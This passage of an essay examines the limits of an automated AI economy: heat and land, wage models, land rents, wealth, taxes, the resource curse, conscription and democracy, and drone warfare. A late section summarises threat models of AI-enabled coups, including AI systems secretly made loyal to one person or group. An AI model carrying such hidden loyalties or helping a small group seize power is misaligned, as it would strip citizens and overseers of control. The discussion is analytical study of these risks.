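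Solar panels add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, a field reflects 20 per cent and a panel reflects 10 per cent. The panel then absorbs an extra 20 watts and delivers 40 watts of electricity. A typical nuclear plant releases about 120 watts of heat to deliver the same 40 watts, six times the panel's extra heat. On bright desert sand that reflects 35 per cent, the panel would absorb an extra 50 watts and lose much of its advantage. Putting panels in deserts would therefore spare farmland but heat the planet more than putting them on fields.

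Space is the greater difficulty. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that panels on all of the world's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, leaving no room for farms, forests or towns. Six doublings would already take about 32 million square kilometres, more than the area of Africa. Materials would also be in short supply. A system of 1,000 terawatts would need 884 million tonnes of copper, and known reserves are 980 million.

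An industry that ran on nuclear power would therefore overheat people at roughly the same point in its growth as one that ran on solar power would take their land. Competition for land could hurt people several doublings sooner by raising rents and food prices.

The robots could eventually reach the same limit. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoids if they ran on 5 per cent of incoming sunlight and were as efficient as human bodies. That is about 12,000 robots for each person alive. But they would need 10,000 terawatts, which is more than covering every continent would supply by Binder's estimate. That many robots would have to spread over the oceans, operate on a much hotter planet or leave Earth.

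### Moving industry into space

A factory in orbit would radiate its heat into space and take up no farmland. Only energy used on Earth or beamed down to it would still warm the planet. Data centres would be the easiest to move in one respect, because they send back only signals. A steelworks would have to send its products down to Earth, unless its customers had moved too.

Space also has far more energy. By Yudkowsky's calculation, the Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth, enough for another 31 doublings. Collectors in space could also shade the Earth, and blocking 1 per cent of its sunlight would roughly cancel the heat from 1,280 terawatts of industry.

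Whether moving industry into space would protect people depends on when it moved. Industry would have to start on Earth, where the mines, ports and power lines are, and it would keep doubling there while engineers worked out how to operate without them. Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry takes about twenty years to become self-sufficient, and on Binder's timetable, industry on Earth would reach the planet's heat limit before then. An AI that cared slightly about people could delay growth on Earth or build in space faster than Metzger's team imagined, but a company that paid nothing for the heat it released would have little reason to do either.

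People would not need most of this growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Four doublings would multiply output by sixteen. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 320 terawatts and release heat equal to about a quarter of one per cent of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Governments could agree to stop roughly there, or to allow further growth only in space. But if output doubled every year, a country that broke the agreement would have four times the industry of the others within two years, and each government would know this when it signed.

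## Whether people could still afford land, energy and food

Whether people could afford higher rents and food prices would depend on what they earned, what they owned and how much the owners of machines could pay for the same land and power. Economists have mostly modelled wages, and they disagree about whether wages would rise or fall.

### How fixed land pulls wages down

Matthew Barnett made the pessimistic case for Epoch AI in January 2025. He starts from a standard formula for output:

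*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines and buildings) and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. Barnett assumes that AGI can replace people at every task, including physical ones, so each new AI counts as more labour. Investors can add AIs and machines but not land.

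In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, and land and technology stay the same, the formula multiplies wages by

1000^(*a* + *b* − 1) = 1000^(−*c*).

If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, wages fall to 50% of their old level. If land matters more, with *a* at 0.4 and *b* and *c* both at 0.3, they fall to 12.6%, or about an eighth. To keep wages where they were, technology would have to double output per unit of input in the first example and raise it eightfold in the second.

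Wages fall much further when measured in land. In the first example, output grows about 500-fold and landowners get a constant share of it, so the rent on a hectare rises 500-fold while wages halve. A day's pay then rents a thousandth as much land as before. This fraction is the same whatever the exponents are, and better technology doesn't change it, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. A few good inventions might therefore leave workers able to buy plenty of factory goods but unable to rent a field.

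Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, each new batch of AIs would push wages down. When all workers are human, wages stop falling at subsistence, because below that level people starve and the workforce shrinks. AIs could go on working for as long as their pay covered their energy, which might cost far less than the food a human needs.

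He guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. A shortage of land is the main reason for the 100-year forecast. Over 20 years, the more likely cause is a shortage of factories, railways and other equipment after a sudden, enormous increase in workers. If a thousand times as many workers shared the same equipment, wages in the first example would fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If automated factories could double their output every year, as Binder estimates, the equipment shortage would probably be brief, but land would also run short sooner.

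These are forecasts of wages and not of welfare, as Barnett stresses, because people may have other income.

### Why Restrepo finds that wages rise

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), also assumes that AI can do every kind of work, but concludes that average wages would end up higher than before AGI. In his model, each task AI does uses computing power that could be used for something else. Suppose replacing an accountant for an hour uses computing power that would otherwise produce $40 worth of goods. The accountant can then earn $40 an hour, even if the AI is better at accounting.

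If all work is essential to growth, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the total amount of compute and *H* is the amount it would take to replace every human worker. The human workforce is like one more data centre that never gets any bigger. As companies build real ones, people's share of income tends to zero, although their pay does not fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸. He also cites an estimate that the world's compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, in which case people's work would earn about one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

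Some work, such as hospitality, crafts and academic economics, may stay entirely with people because growth doesn't depend on it. Wages for this work would not keep rising, though, because anyone who charged more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the job would lose it to a machine.

To show that average wages can't fall, Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and work as they did before. They would produce as much there as they earned before AI. A competitive economy uses its workers as productively as it can, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument applies only to the average worker, and someone with a scarce skill could lose much of their income as soon as AI learned it.

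But the zone would also need fields, water and power. Restrepo writes that his logic "breaks down" if the economy relies on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. His result differs from Barnett's because he lets compute grow without limit and leaves out fixed land. If *c* is zero in Barnett's formula, the thousandfold expansion multiplies wages by 1000⁰, or 1, so wages no longer fall. The two economists can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still make opposite predictions about pay.

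Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it didn't, combined income from wages and land rents would still rise, and that people own the land. That would help people as a group, but those who own no land would receive none of the rent.

A limit on compute would help workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if compute is capped, and automating some essential physical job would take more than the total available, people keep that job permanently. This result depends on a scarcity similar to the one in Noah Smith's argument about doctors, and it has the same weakness if energy or land is what limits compute.

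### When wages would collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as depending on whether investment keeps pace with automation. They divide work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing each requires. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks and displaced workers crowd into those that remain, which lowers pay. Investment raises pay because the new machines' output is of little use until someone does the remaining tasks. Wages collapse when an extra worker becomes worth no more than an extra machine, which can happen before machines can do every task.

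| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, and output grows by about 2% a year |
| **AGI in 20 years** | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| **AGI in 5 years** | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
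| **Burst of automation** | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The collapse in wages is only partial. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. An American earning $60,000 would be left with about $21,000, which would be disastrous for anyone with a mortgage but would still buy food at today's prices.

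The outlook is worse when the model includes a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. Each new machine has less land or ore to work with and earns less, so investors eventually stop adding machines, while automation continues. In the end the wage equals the return just high enough for savers to replace worn-out machines, which is 0.14 with the model's figures. For a worker whose wage started at 1.4, that would be equivalent to a fall from $60,000 to $6,000.

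These simulations hold the general level of technology constant. Korinek and Suh show separately that wages could rise along with everything else if machines also did research. They also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and slowing automation. Either could keep wages up, but slower automation would mean giving up a growing share of output.

### What happened to the horses

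Wassily Leontief, whose tables Binder used, warned in 1966 that workers could go the way of the horse. His warning seemed plausible in the recession of 1982 but has seemed less so since. But horses also benefited from machinery for a long time before it replaced them. A horse could pull fifty times as much in a canal barge as in a cart, and cargo traffic grew so much that horses stayed in demand. Railways later destroyed competing coach services, and the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. Horses were still needed to carry passengers and parcels to and from the stations, however, and English transport employed about four times as many horses in 1901 as in 1851.

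Engines replaced horses only after becoming small and adaptable. Early tractors were huge and could do little except plough, harrow and drive other machinery. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, which appeared in 1924, could work between rows of growing crops, and rubber tyres later made tractors good at hauling. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 per cent from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they still needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, and their work was no longer worth the total cost of keeping them.

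The United States now has seven million horses, according to the Freakonomics Radio episode *The Ultimate Dance Partner* (2025). That is more than it had in 1960. Most of them are kept for pleasure and depend on what their owners are willing to spend on them.

Economists who think people will do better than horses point out that engines were far better than horses at nearly everything, whereas AI's lead over people is uneven. AI may be a thousand times as productive as a person at writing code but only twice as good at teaching the piano. More AIs would then free people to specialise in work where AI's lead is small. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools, as farmers did with tractors, and they have money, much of which they spend on being looked after by other people.

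The uneven lead would protect people less if AIs were cheap to make. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while a company can copy an AI in minutes, so it can add another AI wherever one is even slightly better value than a person. The argument about tools also assumes that people could afford to use them. If a digger earns $500 a day with an AI at the controls and $300 with a human, the AI's owner can offer $400 a day to rent it, which is more than the human could earn with it. People who were outbid for every machine would earn only what they could produce by hand.

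People would still need land, but unlike horses, they can own it. The comparison with horses therefore fits a worker without property much better than it fits a landowner.

### An auction for a hectare

Suppose the owners of some AI chips want to rent a hectare of farmland and cover it with solar panels. The most they would pay is whatever remains of the chips' earnings after they have paid for the panels, the chips, the upkeep and a normal profit. Let *E* be the electricity the hectare yields in a year, *s* the surplus left from each kilowatt-hour and *n* the number of people the hectare could feed. To keep it as farmland, each of those people must pay

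*E* × *s* / *n*.

These inputs are rough assumptions. A good solar farm today averages about 10 watts per square metre of site, counting nights and clouds, so a hectare yields about 877,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people and 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or about five people per hectare, ignoring pasture and fishing. Nobody knows how large the surplus would be in an economy run by machines, so the table uses three values.

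| Surplus per kilowatt-hour | Highest rent for the hectare, per year | Cost to each of five people, per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $877 | $175 | $0.48 |
| 1 cent | $8,770 | $1,754 | $4.80 |
| 10 cents | $87,700 | $17,540 | $48 |

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, puts the price of pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre, or $2,270 a hectare. An owner who wanted a 5 per cent return would charge about $114 a year per hectare, which is $23 for each of five people. Good cropland costs more, but the one-cent bid is still far higher.

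At one cent, the land to grow one person's food would cost $4.80 a day, and hundreds of millions of people now live on less than $3 a day. Someone whose pay had fallen to $6,000 a year would spend 29 per cent of it on that land before paying anyone to farm it.

Better farming would reduce the cost. A field that yields 10 tonnes of wheat provides enough calories for about 37 people if they eat nothing else, so matching the one-cent bid would cost each of them $237 a year. Factories might also make food from electricity. If a tenth of the energy ended up in the food, a person who needs 100 watts of food energy would require a kilowatt of electricity, or 100 square metres of panels, and the land would cost about $88 a year. But the machines' owners would have better technology too. Binder expects his panel design to deliver 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, and with such panels their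 bids for land would be four times as high.

### Why machines would go to empty places first

Nobody would pay $8,770 for a wheat field if a desert offered the same sunshine for almost nothing. What a field can charge depends on its advantage over the worst land that anybody is using, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Suppose a hectare of desert rents for $20 a year, and the longer cables and other inconveniences add 0.05 cents to each kilowatt-hour. The most that anyone would pay to put panels on equally sunny farmland is then

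$20 + 877,000 × $0.0005 ≈ $458,

or about $92 for each of the five people it feeds. The much higher bids in the table would appear only when the empty land ran out.

Trammell and Patel expect factories to spread easily into the least populated parts of the world once they no longer need workers nearby, and perhaps later into international waters and space. At sea, cold water is available for cooling, but salt and storms make floating structures expensive to maintain. Owners would move to orbit when launching equipment became cheaper than renting more land. Even sparsely populated land is often in use. Herders live in most deserts, and many of them have no legal title to the land, so they could not sell it.

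How long the empty places lasted would depend on how fast machines multiplied. With Binder's panels, the Sahara could supply about 370 terawatts, or 18 times the energy people use now, which is enough for energy use to double a little over four times. A fifth doubling would need almost another Sahara. In the fast case worked out from Binder's figures, the fourth doubling comes about eight years after full automation and the fifth a year later. If each doubling took thirty years, the Sahara alone would be enough for more than a century.

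### What data centres do to prices today

For now, companies want to build data centres near working power grids rather than in the Sahara. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2026, put data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected 950 by 2030.

The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and may use 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would therefore increase their share from 1.7 to 3 per cent and account for just under a tenth of the growth in demand. Most of the rest would come from industry, transport and cooling.

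The effect on a particular town can be much larger. By 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a big refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Whether the neighbours' bills rise depends on the local grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and power stations and sells 10 terawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that spending. A data centre then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If the utility has capacity to spare, it can spread the same spending over more sales, and the price falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend another $400 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for the expansion. The IEA recommends charges that divide such costs fairly.

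Developers will also pay a lot to avoid waiting. Some in the United States are building their own gas-fired power stations because grid connections take so long. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, such a station must have 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre needs. Firms in such a hurry may well outbid residents for a convenient site, even if plenty of desert is available elsewhere.

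Data centres can raise electricity bills this decade, but they are nowhere near taking the farmland that grows the world's food. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre could supply them with 950 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 108 gigawatts, from about 10,800 square kilometres. That is roughly the area of Jamaica and less than 0.1 per cent of the world's cropland.

### Who owns the machines

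If wages fell, people would depend on what they owned, and most people own little that would gain much value from automation. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 per cent of Americans hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own. The next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the poorer half holds 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

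Many others own a house, but a house in Kansas City isn't useful for making robots, and much of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy nearly 450 acres of that Montana pasture. If machines bid up the price of land, the rancher would become rich, while the family would gain little because its house sits on a small plot. Ordinary savers also have trouble investing in young AI companies, which are often private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

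The essay revives the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers, so investment used to raise wages and lower the return on capital. Once robots can do the work, they argue, nearly everything will end up with whoever was richest at the start and saved the most, unless governments redistribute it.

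In reply, the economist Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income need not fall to zero. It would do so only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital kept growing without limit. A shortage of something like land could stop that growth, and so could obsolescence. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, new machines must always earn 33 per cent a year to be worth adding.

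This is a good objection to the claim about shares, but it is less reassuring about whether people could afford food. Albrecht relies on scarce land to halt the growth of capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, scarce land also halts that growth, and wages fall as a result. Workers could keep a decent share of income and still spend most of it on rent.

A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay doubted that heirs would inherit the economy. The reader argued that new kinds of capital would appear so quickly that AIs would spot and buy the best of them before people knew what they were.

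### Taxes, dividends and reserved farmland

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide because investors can build their next factory in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts putting all new money into the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, or within a year at 100 per cent. Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would lead people to save less and build fewer machines, which would lower wages while production still needed workers. He notes that another economist, Basil Halperin, has suggested taxing consumption or land instead.

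Land can't be moved abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much there is. Bonnet, Chapelle and colleagues find in *Land is back, it should be taxed, it can be taxed* that the best tax system in their model taxes land and leaves capital alone. Trammell and Patel agree that land is a good thing to tax but doubt that a land tax would raise enough to limit inequality. Non-urban land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that.

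It might raise enough for the more modest goal of feeding people, though. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so 5 per cent of it is roughly $700 a person. If output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, that would rise to $7,000. The share would probably grow too, because little else would be scarce in a world full of solar panels and robot factories.

A dividend paid out of land rents would also rise as machines bid rents up, unlike the fixed monthly payment in the valley. The world has about 13 billion hectares of ice-free land, or 1.6 hectares per person. If governments collected all the rent and shared it equally, each person would receive the rent on 1.6 average hectares. Growing one person's food takes about 0.2 hectares of cropland. People could therefore still afford to rent that cropland after rents had risen a thousandfold, as long as its rent per hectare was less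 than eight times the average.

But few governments would share the money across borders. Mongolia has more than 40 hectares of land per person, while Bangladesh has less than 0.1. National dividends would make Mongolians rich but leave Bangladeshis to buy food on a world market where demand from machines sets the price of land. Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor countries to become harder to close anyway, because poor countries have caught up mainly by putting their workers to better use. They call the hope of redistribution between countries "even more utopian" than a worldwide tax.

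Governments could also simply forbid anyone to turn cropland into anything else. People would then compete for food only with one another, although the rich could still use the fields to fatten cattle while the poor went short of bread. The ban would cost the machine economy surprisingly little. Cropland is about 12 per cent of the land that is not under ice. In Barnett's formula, taking that much away from industry reduces output by

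1 − 0.88^0.1 ≈ 1.3 per cent

if *c* is 0.1, and by 3.8 per cent if *c* is 0.3. In an economy ten times the size of today's, even 1.3 per cent would be worth about $15 trillion a year, and industry would have that much to gain from getting the ban lifted.

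## Whether people could keep their rights once no one needed them as workers or soldiers

Laws that reserved farmland or shared out land rents would protect people only as long as governments upheld them. Governments now have practical reasons to keep citizens reasonably content, because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight in wars. Binder argues that this need has helped to keep governments accountable and that full automation would remove it.

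### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and large companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A government that wants more revenue builds schools, roads and reliable courts because people who have them earn more and pay more tax. Similarly, technology companies do their programmers' laundry so that they can spend more time on profitable work.

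If AI did the work, states would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that used AI, and would gain nothing by educating people who would never earn a wage. Drago and Laine argue that nobody powerful would then have a reason to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind one that didn't.

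The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who can get money from oil or minerals doesn't have to ask people for it. Binder thinks full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Drago and Laine suggest watching tax revenue for signs of this, and would take it as a warning if rich countries came to depend on AI companies as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

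They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

### What oil money does to governments

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether a country's oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, with each government scored from 0 to 10 for democracy, and allowed for a country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD. He estimated that depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's democracy score by 1.5 points.

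Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money beyond what it collects from them. Oil also did less damage in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

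Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed up on this in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil kept countries from becoming democratic. Most of the 53 resource-dependent states they examined had become more democratic.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Many oil states had become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but they had fallen behind other countries.

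Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when most oil-exporting developing countries seized the assets of the foreign companies that had been taking most of the profits. Oil seems to have started helping autocrats stay in power once they received the profits. By analogy, a government that owned the machines, or relied on taxes from them, would be at greater risk of the resource curse than one whose AI companies kept their profits. But those companies might then become powerful enough to be dangerous themselves.

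*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the research that followed, including a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Companies avoid investing in badly governed countries, so bad government should reduce oil production, contrary to skeptics' suggestion that it might increase it. The review also describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers. A "taxation" treatment led them to monitor officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not. If people monitor a government because they pay for it, they might monitor it less closely when its revenue comes from machines instead.

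Almost all the strong evidence concerns autocracies that stay autocratic. Among studies of existing democracies, some find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find harm only where incomes are low or institutions weak. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that researchers still don't agree on whether the resource curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that an enormous oil discovery has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts.

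Autocrats with oil also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people in an automated state, because AI could spot a revolt early and armed drones could put it down.

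### People who keep their rights without working

Norway gets nearly a third of its state revenue from oil and is one of the best-governed countries in the world. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But the country had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries may find its success hard to copy. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this.

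Norway is an encouraging example of what good institutions can do with a windfall. It is weaker evidence of what happens to people nobody needs, because Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve as conscripts.

Pensioners, young children and many severely disabled people are a better test, because they neither work nor fight, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. Drago and Laine themselves list moral change since the Enlightenment, greater wealth and the state's interest in productive citizens among the reasons states came to help the poor. Automation would remove only the last of these reasons, and it would greatly increase wealth.

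However, all three groups live among people whom the state does need and who have reasons to protect them. Workers expect to grow old, parents vote with their children's interests in mind, and anyone can have a disabled brother. Under full automation, the state would no longer need these protectors either. Pensioners can also vote, and automation would not by itself take that right away.

In Nazi Germany, where nobody could vote the government out, doctors and officials killed at least 200,000 disabled people, whom propaganda had portrayed as a burden on taxpayers. Protests by relatives and clergy helped persuade Hitler to halt the central gassing programme in 1941, though the killing went on by other means. The regime was fighting a war and had reason to worry about the protesters' morale, but a government with an automated economy and army would have less reason to.

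### Armies and the vote

Governments have often given men the vote when they needed them to fight. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a mass army fights well only if its conscripts make an effort, so rulers have to offer them something in return. In 1917, for example, when Canada needed conscripts and the public didn't want conscription, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses.

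*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests the idea on countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. It uses 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year when some men still could not vote. In 47 of them, the government extended the vote to more men. The paper estimates the chance of an extension in any one year, after allowing for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

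| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **No conscription** | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| **Conscription** | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Over a four-year war, the chance would be 1 − 0.881⁴, or about 40 per cent, with conscription and about 6 per cent without it. As a check, Ingesson and colleagues found no such effect for extensions of the vote to women alone, whom hardly any country conscripted. This makes it more likely that military service itself won men the vote, although 47 extensions is a small sample.

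The vote did not necessarily give people power over the government. The German Empire let all men over 25 vote in 1871, after the war with France, but the emperor still chose the chancellor. Ingesson and colleagues found no connection between conscription and becoming a democracy. Governments may have extended the vote more from fear of revolution than from gratitude to soldiers. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and found that governments extended the vote when unrest in neighbouring countries made revolution seem more likely. They also found some evidence that war played a part.

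If fear was the main reason, automation would still be a problem, since rulers with reliable armed machines would have less to fear from a crowd. Weapons have already shifted the balance in this direction, because a small loyal force with modern arms can hold off a very large number of protesters. *Jumping the Gun*, by Hariri and Wingender (2023), follows the spread of 29 military technologies from 1820 to 2010 and finds that they reached most countries well before economic development did. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by the same researchers, reports that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democratic as less well-armed ones with similar incomes.

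However, those rulers still needed the small force to be loyal. Rights are also easier to keep than to win. Many Western European countries ended conscription after the Cold War, and none of them took the vote away from men who no longer had to serve. But their governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, so ending conscription removed only one reason to listen to them.

### War without recruits

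The size of armies has depended on technology before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, attributes the rise of mass armies in the nineteenth century to railways, which made it possible to supply millions of soldiers. It attributes their decline in the late twentieth century to precise long-range weapons, which made such large armies less useful. Automated industry could reduce the need for soldiers further, because a state could turn factory output into military force without recruiting anyone to fight.

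Binder points out that a country with few people but a large automated industry could then defeat a much more populous one. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival could make four times as many drones and shells while both devoted the same share of their output to them.

This would put pressure on governments that spent their output on people. Suppose two countries start level, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. At Binder's doubling times of 12 and 20 months, they would grow in five years by factors of

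2^(60/12) = 32 and 2^(60/20) = 8,

so the more generous country would have a quarter of the other's output. It would also suffer if it insisted on human control of its weapons. If every drone needs a pilot, a country with 10,000 pilots can fly only 10,000 drones at once, however many its factories make. Commanders who feared losing a war might let the machines choose their own targets, and they would then need fewer people who could refuse an order.

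In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They suggest that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. Thirty years is about how long an economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year takes to double. But the advantage would be that large only if the extra output also went into research, because twice as many of today's tanks would not be equivalent to an army from thirty years in the future.

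A country with a quarter of its rival's industry might also be safe enough. Nuclear weapons already let small states deter much larger ones, and defenders don't always need to match an attacker's production. The pressure to neglect people would be strongest if no such deterrent worked, for example if swarms of cheap interceptors could stop missiles.

Ukraine offers the best evidence of how far machines have replaced soldiers. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives a Ukrainian figure of 302,000 Russian casualties from attack drones between January and late October, about 1,000 a day. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military, hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November.

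Robots are also taking over some military transport. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

These figures come from Ukraine, one side in the war, and may be too high. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff had separately counted only 3,213 such robots since 2022. She also reports Ukraine's claim that these losses are forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again.

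Bad weather has a similar effect. In *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, Vivdych reports that the drone forces' count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog. People still pilot and repair most of the drones, and infantry hold the ground. Machines in Ukraine now do much of the killing and a growing share of the hauling, but both governments still need many soldiers.

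### How a few people could seize power

A government that no longer needs its people might neglect them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines another danger, that a small group could take over the government without needing human soldiers or officials. In the past, anyone who seized power needed troops to occupy the ministries and clerks to keep working for the new rulers. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could replace the people who might refuse.

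Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help people seize power. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that were loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone might secretly make systems loyal to them, so that an army believed it controlled machines that actually obeyed somebody else. Or a few people at a company or in a government might have sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's, which they could use to plan and carry out a takeover. In every case the machines would be doing what someone wanted, so making AI obedient would not prevent a takeover and could make one easier.

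Human soldiers are not a perfect safeguard either. A revolt by French officers against Charles de Gaulle failed because conscripts refused to obey them, but conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973, and Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than those with professional ones. Still, plotters have always had to worry that soldiers would refuse, and this probably deterred many from trying. The number of coups that happened gives little idea of how many were prevented this way. Machines that could not refuse orders would remove that deterrent.

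The new rulers might not want to hurt anyone. As with Greenblatt's AI, even a slight concern for people might be enough for them to keep everyone comfortable. But people could not remove them if they were cruel, or choose their successors.

### Whether owners can keep what they own

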